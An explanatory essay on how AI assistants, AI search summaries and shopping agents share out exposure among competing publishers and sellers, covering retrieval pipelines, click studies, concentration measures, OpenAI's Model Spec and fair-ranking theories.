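# How AI assistants allocate attention among competing sources, products and viewpoints

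## How a short answer shares out attention

AI assistants are language-model products that answer questions or act for a user. They include chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, the AI summaries in search engines, and the shopping agents that several companies launched in 2026. Many of their answers involve a choice among competitors. A request for running shoes produces two or three brand names, a medical question produces a handful of linked pages, and a question about a disputed policy produces a few sentences for each side. Publishers, sellers, brands and creators compete to appear in the answer because the user gives almost no attention to options it leaves out.

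Exposure is a supplier's chance of being seen, given where and how often it appears. Attention is what users look at, click or act on. An assistant distributes exposure, which only partly determines attention. People disagree about whether this allocation should serve the user who asked, the suppliers competing to be named, the company that runs the assistant, or the wider market and public. Much of the disagreement depends on facts about how exposure is distributed.

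A conventional search page also favours the results at the top, but it leaves the rest in view and has room for far more of them than a short answer does. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recorded tens of thousands of Google searches and found 7 to 10 ordinary results on most of the pages.

### From question to answer

Assistants that consult the web commonly use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a method in which a system fetches documents and a language model writes an answer from them. Kim and Diaz (2025), in *Towards Fair RAG*, describe the basic sequence:

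1. The system turns the user's question into a search query.
2. A retriever scores the documents in its collection against the query and ranks them.
3. The system keeps the top k documents, where k is some small number, and drops the rest.
4. It puts the question and those k documents into a prompt, the text that the language model takes as input.
5. The model writes the answer, and may or may not credit the documents.

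Commercial products complicate the first step. Google's *AI features and your website*, a guide for site owners, describes a "query fan-out" technique, which issues several related searches across subtopics to develop a response. On a podcast reported by Search Engine Journal, Nikola Todorovic, a director in Google's search division, said that the searches run in parallel and the system then merges their results into one answer. A question about shoes for a first marathon might also trigger searches on cushioning, durability and price. This widens the pool of candidates, because a page that ranks poorly for the question as typed can still be found through a related search.

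The third step narrows the pool again. In Kim and Diaz's illustration, a user asks about running shoes and the retriever finds four equally relevant documents about different companies. If the retriever passes only two of them to the model, the model will probably leave the other two companies out of its answer. An ordinary retriever is deterministic, meaning it returns the same ranking for the same query, so the same two documents are excluded every time. If the retriever passed on more documents but the answer still named only two brands, the cut would happen in the model instead.

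Assistants sometimes answer from what the model learned in training, without retrieving anything. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) examined logs of assistants with search switched on and found no visits to relevant sites for 24% of answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o and 34% of answers from Google's Gemini. In those cases, a supplier's exposure depends on the training data, so newly published material cannot change it.

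### Retrieved, used, shown

A supplier can succeed or fail at three points in this sequence: whether the retriever gives the model its document, whether the model uses the document to write the answer, and whether the answer names or links the supplier where the user sees it. Outsiders can directly observe only the last, so most measurements of "visibility" in AI answers are measurements of names and links.

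Kim and Diaz warn that even if a retriever treats sources evenly, the model may not use all of them. They measure a document's usefulness to the model by comparing the quality of its answers with and without the document in the prompt. If the model scores 0.50 without the document and 0.70 with it, the gain is 0.20. A document that produces no gain counts as useless, however well it matches the query. Kim and Diaz thus base merit (the quality supposed to earn exposure) on this gain, whereas search evaluations usually base it on a judge's assessment of whether the page is relevant to the query.

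An assistant may also use a source without crediting it, though this gap is hard to measure. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* subtracted the number of websites each answer cited from the number of relevant websites the system had visited, and found a gap in 61% of answers. The study calls this exploitation. That seems too strong for at least some cases, because a system can reasonably leave out a page it opened but found unhelpful. The logs don't settle the matter, since the researchers suspect that filtering had already removed many of the visits from GPT-4o's logs.

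An answer can also give a publisher visibility by citing its page for claims the page does not support. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) checked the citations that 14 models attached to research reports. For 12 of the 14, more than 94% of links worked, and for the leading models over 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the share of claims that passed a check against the cited page ranged from 24% for the weakest model to 77% for the best.

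The number of sources cited in an answer varies widely between products. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) collected answers to 651 queries over 90 days. ChatGPT cited 2.0 distinct pages per answer and Gemini 10.1, while Perplexity cited nothing in 96% of its answers. The 2025 study, however, had found that Gemini cited nothing in 92% of its answers. The results may differ partly because products change within a year and partly because researchers access them in different ways. *When Attention Becomes Exposure in Generative Search* (Alipour, Kargar and Zihayat, 2026) found that Perplexity's programming interface, which other software uses, returned fewer and more limited citations than the page ordinary users see.

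### What people look at and click

People have a position bias, which means they favour an option because of its place in a list, regardless of its quality. On search pages without an AI summary at the top, Agarwal and Sen counted 0.23 clicks per search on the first result, 0.09 on the second and 0.05 on the third. These raw counts exaggerate the bias, because search engines try to put better results higher, so the decline reflects both position and quality. Language models have position biases of their own when they choose from a list.

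Their experiment is more informative than the slope. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 people in the United States to use a browser extension for two weeks. One randomly chosen group saw Google as usual, including AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places on many result pages. For a second group, the extension removed the overviews and moved the remaining results up so that no blank space revealed the change. Overviews appeared, or would have appeared if not removed, on about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the overview averaged 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, against 0.61 for people who did not. The share of searches with no outside click was 72% with the overview and 54% without. On the other searches, the two groups behaved alike. In a later account of the trial, Agarwal and Sen put the loss of clicks at 39.8% and added that links inside the overviews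 drew only about 8% of all clicks.

When an overview appeared above the first ordinary result, clicks on that result fell from 0.23 to 0.12 per search, though its rank among the links did not change. The overview may have answered the question, leaving no reason to click, or it may have taken the place where people look. Overviews lower down the page barely changed clicks (0.68 with, 0.69 without), which favours the second explanation. But Google chooses where each overview goes, and it may place them lower for questions where people would click through anyway. Agarwal and Sen give the same caution.

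A third group in the trial got AI Mode, Google's fully conversational search. This group made 0.36 clicks to outside sites per search, compared with 0.52 for ordinary Google across all searches. Many in the AI Mode group dropped out or got around the extension, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Older observational data from Pew Research Center point the same way. Users clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to Google pages with an AI summary and on 15% of visits to pages without one. TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%* reports that the sample was 900 US adults and 68,879 searches, 18% of which produced a summary. Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of question than for others, so Pew's gap combines the effect of the summary with the effect of the question. The randomised trial removes that problem and still shows a large drop.

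The evidence for standalone chatbots is thinner and relies on self-reports. In Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a survey across 27 markets, 4% of respondents said they always or often click through to news sources from chatbots, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. But the 4% is a share of all respondents, and only 9% use chatbots for news at all, so it works out to under half of those users. That suggests much more clicking than the logged behaviour on Google, but people don't report their own clicking reliably.

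### Putting a number on concentration

Two measures recur in research on how unequally exposure falls. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when all suppliers have equal shares, to nearly 1, when one supplier has everything. To compute it, take the difference between the shares of every pair of suppliers, add up those differences, and divide by the number of suppliers times the total:

G = Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (n × Σ xᵢ), with the upper sum over each pair once.

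The Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI), which comes from the study of market competition, squares each supplier's percentage share and adds the squares. One supplier with a 100% share scores 100², or 10,000. Five equal suppliers score 5 × 20², or 2,000. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal suppliers that would produce the same score.

Suppose five products are almost equally relevant to a question, and attention falls with position as 1/log₂(1 + position), a discount often used to evaluate search engines.

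| Product | Relevance | Attention weight | Share on a page of five | Share in an answer naming two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.80 | 1.00 | 34% | 61% |
| B | 0.79 | 0.63 | 21% | 39% |
| C | 0.78 | 0.50 | 17% | 0% |
| D | 0.77 | 0.43 | 15% | 0% |
| E | 0.76 | 0.39 | 13% | 0% |
| HHI | | | about 2,280 | about 5,260 |
| Gini | | | 0.19 | 0.65 |

On the ranked page, product A already gets 2.6 times the exposure of E, though it is only about 5% more relevant. If exposure were proportional to relevance, every product's share would be between 19% and 21%, and the HHI would be almost exactly 2,000. The short answer is far more concentrated than the page, with exposure equivalent to a market of 1.9 equal suppliers rather than 4.4. C gets no exposure in the answer because its relevance score is 0.01 below B's, a difference that could easily be noise.

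Most of the jump comes from cutting the number of sources, and very little comes from their order. If users give every citation equal attention, as Alipour and colleagues assume, the page scores 2,000 and the answer 5,000, so position adds less than 300 points to either.

The size of the jump depends on how people read the ranked page. Agarwal and Sen measured clicks that fall off much faster than the logarithmic discount. The second result got 39% as many clicks as the first, while the formula gives 63%. With their click rates as weights, the page of five scores roughly 3,700 and the answer of two roughly 6,000. A short answer takes less attention away from the suppliers at the bottom of the list if users already ignored most of it.

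Unlike the HHI, the Gini coefficient changes when products with no exposure are left out. The 0.65 in the table counts all five products, including the three with no exposure. Counting only the two products named in the answer would give 0.11, which could suggest that exposure was close to equal. The HHI is 5,260 either way, because zero squared adds nothing. Lists of cited sources contain no zeros, so a Gini coefficient computed from such a list omits the suppliers that the answer excluded.

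### When the assistant also buys

Personal agents shorten the list further because they can complete a purchase. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse, send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects. Forlini (2026) reported on December 2 in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI had opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, after starting with the $100 plan, and had extended them to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that US subscribers on the $20 plan also got Wallet, which completes purchases inside ChatGPT once the user approves them.

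Meta launched its rival agent, Muse, in September. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said in Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set it up within a month and a half. About a quarter of them use it on any given day, and more than a quarter of users shop with it, with an average purchase of over $200. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced its release in the European Union on December 7.

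Agents still place a tiny share of all online orders. Manic (2026) reported in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* that agents placed only about one order in 6,150 that day, although more than half of shoppers used AI to help them choose. A likely reason is that only 23% of adults trust generative AI to handle transactions for them, according to *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026). But agent orders are growing quickly. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which uses data from the fraud-prevention firm's own merchant network, counted 197 times as many over the long Black Friday weekend as in the 2025 peak season, though the starting number must have been very low. In the week to November 29, Muse placed 53% of agent orders on that network, Grok 19% and ChatGPT 18%, and three smaller agents placed the rest. These shares give an HHI of about 3,540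 for the agents themselves.

When an agent makes a single purchase, one seller gets the order, and the user may never see the runners-up unless the agent displays them for approval. This concentrates sales across the market only if agents keep choosing the same seller for different people. Some sellers also drop out before the agent compares products. Forter notes that ChatGPT's and Google's checkout agents can buy only from stores that support the right technical protocol, while agents such as Muse use a store's ordinary pages, where bot defences may block them.

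## The view that an answer should serve the user alone

On this view, an assistant should choose whatever is most useful to the person who asked, and include a publisher or seller only when doing so helps that person. People who hold this view can still care about small publishers and new brands, but they object to an assistant quietly trading the user's interest against someone else's while appearing to give advice.

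### The probability ranking principle

The probability ranking principle is a mathematical form of this view. Under this principle, a search system should list items from most to least likely to be relevant. *A New Ranking Principle for Multimedia Information Retrieval* credits it to Robertson, who published it in 1977 for short texts and library records.

Here, a relevance score of 0.80 means that 80% of the people who ask the question would find the item relevant. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) describes this score as the probability that the "average user" will judge the document relevant. An assistant that knows a user's budget or past purchases is still averaging, though it can do so over a narrower group.

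The case for sorting by this score comes from a formula that Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, use for the usefulness of a whole list, although they go on to argue for limits on the principle:

U = Σ v(position of d) × u(d)

Here u(d) is the expected usefulness of item d, and v is the attention its position gets. Suppose a list has a less useful item directly above a more useful one. Swapping them changes U by the difference in attention between the two positions times the difference in usefulness between the two items. Both differences are positive, so U increases. Repeating such swaps until no such pair remains sorts the list from most to least useful.

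For example, suppose two items have scores of 0.80 and 0.60, and the two positions get attention of 1.00 and 0.63. With the better item first, the total is 0.80 + 0.63 × 0.60, or 1.178. With the worse item first, it is 1.104. The difference of 0.074 is the gap in attention (0.37) times the gap in scores (0.20), as the rule predicts.

The proof doesn't depend on how steeply attention falls. Sorting is best under both the logarithmic discount and the much steeper click rates that Agarwal and Sen measured. The proof also applies to short answers. If attention is zero after second place, for example, the best answer names the two highest-scoring items. On this view, the resulting concentration of attention is a side effect of giving each user the best answer, and not a reason to change that answer.

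### Why leaving things out can help

Comparing products takes time, so a shorter list can be worth more to the user than a longer one. The five shoes in the earlier table have scores from 0.80 down to 0.76, and shoe A alone suits 80% of people. If whether one shoe suits a person has no bearing on whether another does, adding B raises the share who find at least one suitable shoe to 95.8%, adding C to 99.1%, and adding D to 99.8%. Everyone has to read about C, but only about 3 people in 100 would have no suitable shoe without it and find one with it.

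OpenAI promotes its shopping tools on these grounds, claiming that what used to take "hours of searching and tab-hopping" now takes seconds. When it launched its shopping research feature, it said that people want "help making sense of the options". These are a vendor's claims, and there is some evidence against them. In a laboratory experiment by Zac and Gal, people who shopped with a chatbot found the task harder and spent more than people who used ordinary search.

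The calculation also assumes that whether A suits someone is independent of whether B does. If A and B suit exactly the same people, adding B helps nobody, and a fifth of users still have no suitable shoe.

### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, that sets out how its models should behave. It announced the current version on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. This version is organised around five values, the first of which is "faithfulness to human intent". According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, the model may take a side when a user asks it to, but should otherwise approach questions objectively.

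The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec also addresses cases where people ask for things they would regret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should raise considerations the user may have overlooked and then leave the decision to them. If a user asked for the cheapest blender, ChatGPT could warn that it has poor reviews but could not leave it out of the answer.

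The previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), explicitly prohibited the model from pursuing "revenue or upsell for OpenAI" as a goal. In one of its examples, a user who is short of money and needs only coding hints and polished emails asks about upgrading from the free plan. In the approved reply, the model compares the plans and tells the user that the free one may well be enough. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) restated the intention to optimise answers for user benefit, rather than for revenue or for time on site that doesn't benefit the user. OpenAI also said that in its own products it would never use system messages, the instructions it can add to a conversation, to intentionally compromise objectivity. That commitment is one of the Spec's "red-line principles", which Mowshowitz found unchanged in the October version.

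These promises are weaker when another company builds a product on OpenAI's models. The Spec ranks these developers' instructions above users', and Mowshowitz found this order basically unchanged as well. In an example from the 2025 version, a store called Acme tells its assistant not to bring up other stores and to steer customers towards Acme's products. When a customer asks for a competitor's product, the approved reply is to decline and offer something similar from Acme. OpenAI defends this latitude by trusting that developers who restrict users too much will be less competitive. That seems reasonable for an assistant with a store's name on it, since customers know whose it is, but it is less convincing where users can't tell what the assistant has left out.

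OpenAI notes that the Spec "describes the model, not the entire product", so a retriever or product feed in ChatGPT can exclude a supplier before the model makes any choice that the Spec covers. Constantin reports that OpenAI also admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* states that "Product results are not ads" and that ChatGPT may show products when it perceives them as relevant to the user's intent. ChatGPT selects products using data such as prices and descriptions, OpenAI's safety and product policies, and responses the model generates before it considers any new search results. Using those earlier responses gives an advantage to products the model knows from training, whether or not they suit the user better. Once the user picks a product, ChatGPT ranks the merchants selling it by factors such as availability, price, quality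 and whether the merchant is the maker or primary seller. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT won't necessarily show every product, and that the first price shown may not be the lowest.

In what appears to be an earlier version of the page, OpenAI said that ChatGPT selected product results "independently" and that they were not "influenced by any OpenAI partnerships". The current page has neither phrase. Their absence doesn't show that partnerships now affect the results, and OpenAI still says in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that ads "don't change ChatGPT answers". But a user who relied on the earlier wording has lost an assurance that covered more than advertising.

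### Duties like an adviser's

A company can rewrite its own promises, so some people want the law to impose the same obligations. In an essay for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Zac and Gal write that proposals for "fiduciary-like duties" on AI intermediaries deserve serious consideration. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, has a legal duty to put the client's interests first. An assistant's operator would similarly have to put users' interests ahead of those of advertisers or the platform.

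Their reason is that existing consumer law mainly covers false claims, omissions and recognisable advertising. An assistant can influence a purchase without any of these by choosing which products to show and how warmly to describe them. Every sentence in an answer may be true even if the selection favours expensive brands, and a user who sees only that answer has no way to notice.

The proposal goes further than OpenAI's rules. The 2025 Spec compares the assistant to "a conscientious employee reporting to the user or developer", and an employee of Acme can promote Acme's goods, whereas a fiduciary could not. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a store's assistant is an adviser or more like its sales staff. Zac and Gal don't address this, but a sensible test would be whether the user has good reason to think the assistant works for them. A personal agent that spends the user's money through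 the user's accounts would clearly pass.

Enforcement would be harder because an operator can defend any single choice among products that are about equally good. A regulator would have to look at many answers together. If sellers who pay commission are recommended in 90% of such cases, that is evidence of disloyalty.

### Near-ties and noisy scores

Close calls also show a limit of the ranking principle. If two items have the same score, the principle doesn't determine their order, and swapping them changes nothing for the user. If the scores are merely close, it does determine the order, but the order makes very little difference to the user. Reversing the order of the five shoes on the ranked page lowers their total usefulness from 2.314 to 2.286, or about 1.2%. In the answer that names two shoes, replacing B with C lowers usefulness to the user by about 0.5% but moves 39% of the exposure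 from one company to another.

Someone who holds the user-only view can accept all of this. The assistant may rotate among equally good products, since users lose nothing by it, but need not. The harder problem is that the principle also permits the assistant to break a tie in favour of whoever pays. An adviser's duty would probably forbid that to protect the user, because an operator who profits from ties has an incentive to find more of them.

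The scores are also estimates. If 64 people rated each shoe, and 80% found A suitable and 79% found B suitable, the standard error of each score would be about 5 percentage points, five times the gap between them. If nothing else were known about the shoes, there would be roughly a 44% chance that B is the better one. Reducing the standard error of the gap to half the gap would take about 13,000 ratings of each shoe.

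If only one answer is at stake, the assistant should name A, which is still the better bet at 56 to 44. But an assistant that always names A learns little about B, and if B is better, all later users get the worse answer. Singh and Joachims describe a form of diversified ranking that accepts some variety now to learn what serves users best in the long run. Users still benefit, but the person who gets the experimental answer risks a worse one so that others can get better ones. Serving "the user" can therefore mean serving the person asking or serving users in general, and these aims sometimes conflict.

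More data would not fix every score. Singh and Joachims give an example in which employers search for software engineers, and the three male applicants score on average 0.03 higher than the three female applicants. Singh and Joachims point out that this gap could arise because 3% of the employers are prejudiced against women. The scores would then accurately record what employers want, and sorting by them would put every man above every woman. A defender of this view can say that usefulness should mean how well the applicant would do the job, whatever the employer feels. That is a better definition, but it is no longer simply what users would choose.

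### Variety for the user's sake

The formula behind the principle adds up the usefulness of each item, assuming that it doesn't depend on what else is on the list. *Introductory review to quantum information retrieval* (2020) lists this as one of the principle's two assumptions, along with the assumption that users read the results in order, and notes that neither holds in general. *Click Efficiency* (2011) found that sorting by relevance is still optimal if users leave the list only by clicking on something, but that if they may also give up, the best order can depend on what makes them give up.

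The first assumption causes the most trouble for short answers. *Ranking with Diverse Intents and Correlated Contents* (2013) gives an example with nine near-identical items that all suit the same two-thirds of users. Suppose a tenth item suits only the remaining third.

| Answer | Sum of relevance scores | Users who find something suitable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two of the near-identical items | 1.33 | 67% |
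| One of them and the tenth item | 1.00 | 100% |

Under the principle, the first answer ranks highest, but it fails a third of users. *Dynamic Information Retrieval* (2016) examines a similar case, in which one group of users is twice as large as the other, and compares how far users can expect to search before they find something relevant. The list sorted by probability of relevance does better if the subtopics are independent. Without that assumption, a more varied list can do better, even though it moves up a document that is less likely to be relevant.

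Search researchers have built methods to produce this variety. *Efficient Diversification of Web Search Results* (2011) proposes covering each meaning of an ambiguous query in proportion to its probability. If 60% of people mean one thing, 30% another and 10% a third, a page of ten results would have six, three and one. An answer with two places can't match those proportions, and its best choice is probably one item for each of the two most common meanings, which leaves out the last 10% of users. Unlike a results page, an assistant can ask the user what they meant, and the more it learns about what they want, the less it needs to hedge with variety. OpenAI says its shopping research feature asks such questions.

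Users may also treat a set of results as a sample of the world. Singh and Joachims give the example of an image search for "CEO". Even if the relevance scores reflect the true share of women among chief executives, sorting by them can fill the top of the page with men. They use the case to argue for sharing exposure in proportion to relevance, even if the results become somewhat less useful to users. But a page filled with men is also a worse answer for a user who wanted an accurate impression, so a defender of the user-only view could agree with them on this point.

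None of this gives suppliers a right to be included. Singh and Joachims, who favour such rights, write that diversified ranking is "entirely beholden to maximizing utility to the user" and differs from the older principle only in how it measures that utility. Diversified ranking can even make things worse for a supplier. If nine companies sell near-identical shoes, a varied answer has room for one of them, and the user doesn't care which. On the user-only view, an assistant does nothing wrong if it names the same company every time and leaves the other eight with no exposure.

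## The view that sources and sellers are owed a fair share of exposure

People who think suppliers have a right to a fair share of exposure say the eight shoe companies the assistant never names have a complaint of their own, even if every user is satisfied.

In *Equity of Attention*, Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018) point out that drivers, hosts and musicians on online platforms can't earn anything until searchers notice them. Searchers give most of their attention to the top results, so a ride-hailing platform that favours some drivers could leave others without enough work. Singh and Joachims describe exposure as the scarce resource that ranking systems allocate. They make a similar argument about speech, asking whether what people publish online reaches the listeners who would want it.

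Singh and Joachims think some items in a ranking have a stronger claim to exposure than others. In a library search, the reader's interests matter more than the books', whereas job applicants have a lot to lose from how they are ranked. By the same reasoning, a self-employed plumber probably has a stronger claim to exposure from an assistant than a global brand that barely depends on it. The standard formulas include a supplier's merit but not its need.

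Publishers may have a further claim to exposure because their pages may supply the facts in an answer, whereas a product such as a shoe contributes only by being a good option. Biega and colleagues borrow the principle of equity from economics and psychology, under which people's rewards should be proportional to what they contribute.

Recent measurements suggest that exposure in AI answers is scarce. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) found that only 8.3% of the brands in cited pages appeared in the answers. This alone doesn't show unfairness, since a page comparing twenty phones will mention many that don't suit the question. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found that summaries under-represented short sources, by 13.4 percentage points in Search GPT and 17.7 in Google's AI Overviews. Longer pages may have more to offer, but a publisher that answers a question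 concisely could reasonably object.

### Six job applicants

The best-known example is Singh and Joachims's search for a software engineer, in which three men score slightly higher than three women.

| Position | Applicant | Relevance | Attention weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Man | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Man | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Man | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Woman | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Woman | 0.76 | 0.39 |
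| 6 | Woman | 0.75 | 0.36 |

The attention weights use the same logarithmic discount as the earlier shoe example. They average 0.71 for the men and 0.39 for the women, so the women get about 45% less exposure even though their average relevance is only about 4% lower.

Singh and Joachims put the gap at 30%, which seems to be a mistake. The base of the logarithm can't explain the difference, because changing it multiplies every weight by the same number. They may have subtracted the groups' shares of total exposure, which are 64.5% and 35.5%, a difference of 29 percentage points. Later in the paper, they report a ratio of 1.75 between the groups' exposure per unit of relevance, using scores that are all 0.01 higher. That ratio also implies a gap of about 45%.

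The size of the gap depends heavily on how attention falls from one position to the next. If attention halved at each position, the women would get 87.5% less exposure than the men. If an answer named only the top three applicants, the women would get no exposure.

The gap in exposure between groups stays the same however far apart their scores are, provided the order doesn't change. Singh and Joachims (2019), in *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking*, describe ten applicants, five men with a relevance of 0.89 and five women with 0.88. The women's relevance is only 0.01 lower, but under the logarithmic discount they get 46% less exposure. Employers may have their own biases, but here the ranking greatly amplifies a small difference in relevance.

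### Defining a fair share

A system that always shows the same order can't share exposure more evenly, so Singh and Joachims let the order vary at random. An item's exposure is then its average attention over all the positions it might occupy:

Exposure(i) = Σ P(i, j) × v(j), summed over positions j

Here P(i, j) is the probability that item i appears in position j, and v(j) is the attention that position j gets. If the top man and the top woman swapped places half the time, each would get an exposure of 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.43, or about 0.72. If users look equally at everything an answer names, an item's exposure is the probability that the answer names it.

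One possible rule is to give each group equal exposure, which Singh and Joachims call demographic parity. Both groups of applicants would then have an average exposure of 0.55. But this rule ignores merit. If the women's scores were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, they would still get as much exposure as the men, and roughly every second applicant in the list would be unsuitable.

Another rule makes exposure proportional to merit:

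Exposure(group 1) / Merit(group 1) = Exposure(group 2) / Merit(group 2)

Each term is an average over the members of the group. The men would now get an average exposure of 0.56 and the women 0.54, so a 4% gap in relevance would produce a 4% gap in exposure. Individuals within a group could still get very unequal exposure, but Singh and Joachims note that the rule also works with groups of one. If each of the five shoes with scores from 0.80 to 0.76 were its own group, an assistant that named two at a time would include the best shoe in 41% of its answers and the worst in 39%.

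This rule needs a definition of merit. Singh and Joachims (2019) allow merit to be relevance, its square or its square root, depending on the application. An item with relevance 0.80 would get twice as much exposure as one with 0.40 under the first definition, four times as much under the second and 1.4 times as much under the third. In *Fair Ranking as Fair Division*, Saito and Joachims (2022) object that nobody has given a principled reason for any of these choices. The lack of a reason is a serious problem if the claim is about what suppliers deserve, but it matters little for near-ties. An item with relevance 0.80 would get 1.05, 1.11 or 1.03 times as much exposure as one with 0.76, and all three definitions rule out giving one supplier all the exposure.

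Exact proportionality is also sometimes impossible. Suppose one page answers a question fully and nine others barely touch on it. If a results page lists all ten, every position gets some attention, so the nine receive more exposure than their merit warrants. Singh and Joachims therefore relaxed the rule in 2019 so that a worse item may get more exposure per unit of merit than a better one, but not the reverse.

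### Fairness over many answers

Biega and colleagues apply proportionality to individuals. A ranking offers equity of attention if the attention each supplier gets, divided by its relevance, is the same for all suppliers:

a₁ / r₁ = a₂ / r₂, for every pair of suppliers

A single ranking will almost never give items attention that matches their relevance, because relevance depends on the question and the items, while attention depends mostly on position. Two equally relevant items, for example, can't both come first. The mismatch is worse in a short answer, where anything left out gets no attention.

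Biega and colleagues therefore judge fairness over a series of rankings. In their amortized version, each supplier's total attention over the series must be proportional to its total relevance, so a supplier that gets too little in one answer can get more in a later one. They measure unfairness by adding up the gaps:

Unfairness = Σ |Aᵢ − Rᵢ|

Aᵢ is the attention that supplier i has accumulated and Rᵢ is the relevance it has accumulated, after putting both on the same scale.

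Suppose an assistant names one seller per answer, and sellers X and Y have relevance shares of 0.52 and 0.48. After one answer naming X, the unfairness is |1 − 0.52| + |0 − 0.48|, or 0.96. The unfairness falls to 0.08 if the second answer names Y, and rises to 1.92 if it names X again. After 25 answers, an assistant that named X 13 times and Y 12 times would score zero, and one that always named X would score 24. The measure doesn't show who bears the unfairness, since many small shortfalls can add up to the same total as one large one.

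Equality of attention is a different goal, which gives everyone the same amount regardless of relevance. Biega and colleagues recommend it when the relevance scores are probably biased and nobody can confidently correct them, or when a list doesn't answer a query, such as a list of election candidates on an information site. An assistant asked who is standing in an election would be in a similar position.

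Averaging exposure over time won't satisfy everyone. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) notes that some lists, such as those of job candidates, may each have to be fair on their own. A good position in the next search may do little for an applicant who missed a job in this one, especially if the employer has filled the vacancy by then.

### Expected exposure

Adding up attention across different questions can also lead to bad answers. Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020) warn in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* that a system might compensate an item by showing it for the wrong queries. For example, an assistant that gave a company too little exposure in answers about running shoes could compensate by featuring the company's poor hiking boots in answers about boots.

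Diaz and colleagues therefore measure fairness separately for each information need. They hold that equally relevant items should get equal exposure on average over repeated runs of one query, while items with a higher relevance grade still come first. The result depends on how fine the grades are. If all five shoes are graded "relevant", each should appear in 40% of answers that name two, but if the grades distinguish 0.80 from 0.79, the same two shoes appear in every answer.

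To test a system, Diaz and colleagues compare its exposure with a target, which is the exposure each item would get if an ideal system shuffled items at random within each grade. They square the difference for each item and add up the squares. Writing ε for the list of actual exposures and ε* for the targets, the total splits into three terms:

‖ε − ε*‖² = ‖ε‖² − 2 ε·ε* + ‖ε*‖²

The first term measures disparity and grows as exposure becomes more concentrated. The second measures how much of the exposure goes to relevant items. The third is the same whatever the system does.

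Suppose an answer has room for two sources, and the second gets half as much attention as the first. Sources A and B are equally relevant and C is irrelevant. The targets are 0.75 each for A and B and 0 for C, so the third term is 1.125.

| What the system does | Exposure of A, B and C | Disparity term | Relevance term | Squared distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always shows A, then B | 1.00, 0.50, 0 | 1.250 | 2.250 | 0.125 |
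| Alternates A and B at the top | 0.75, 0.75, 0 | 1.125 | 2.250 | 0 |
| Shuffles all three | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.750 | 1.500 | 0.375 |

The full shuffle has the least disparity but is furthest from the target, because a third of the exposure goes to an irrelevant source. Alternating A and B removes the unfairness without losing relevance, but only because A and B are exactly tied and the system scores them as tied. With imperfect scores, Diaz and colleagues found that systems had to give up some relevance to reduce disparity.

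All these measures depend on an estimate of how much attention each position gets. Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022), in *Fair ranking*, point out that such estimates are very uncertain and change with page layout, images and summaries. Some measures also have mathematical faults. Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, found that researchers often adopt fairness measures without checking which results would score best or whether the score is always defined. For example, the ratio used in equity of attention is undefined for an item with zero relevance.

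### Small gaps or uncertain ones

Joachims later defended sharing exposure for a different reason in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (Singh, Kempe and Joachims, 2021). The paper accepts that sorting by merit would be fair, however small the gaps, if a system knew everyone's true merit, which it never does. If two products with ten reviews each average 3.9 and 3.8 stars, there is a good chance that the second is actually better, so always ranking it below the first would be unfair.

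Under their rule, a supplier's chance of a place near the top should match the probability that it belongs there. In the earlier example with 64 ratings per shoe, shoe B had a 44% chance of being better than shoe A. If those were the only two candidates, B should come first in 44% of answers. A policymaker who wanted to limit the loss to users could require only a fraction of that share. If the fraction were one half, B would have to come first in at least 22% of answers.

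The two arguments give similar results when scores are noisy but very different results when scores are accurate. With about 13,000 ratings per shoe and the same gap in the averages, B would have only about a 2% chance of being better, so it would come first in about 2% of answers. If exposure were proportional to merit, B would still get nearly half of it.

The argument from uncertainty is easier to defend. It assumes only that a worse product shouldn't do better than a better one. It also requires only a ranking by merit, so nobody has to decide whether exposure should be proportional to relevance or to its square. But it gives no reason to show a supplier that is known to be second best, even by a very small margin. Someone who thinks such a supplier still deserves a substantial share has to argue that winner-take-all results are unfair in themselves.

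### Biased scores

A rule that makes exposure proportional to relevance scores will reproduce any past bias those scores reflect. Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega (2023) argue in *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* that researchers developed relevance to put results in a useful order, then adopted it as a measure of what suppliers deserve mostly because it was convenient. They propose that scores used for this purpose should be credible, consistent, stable, comparable and available for every item.

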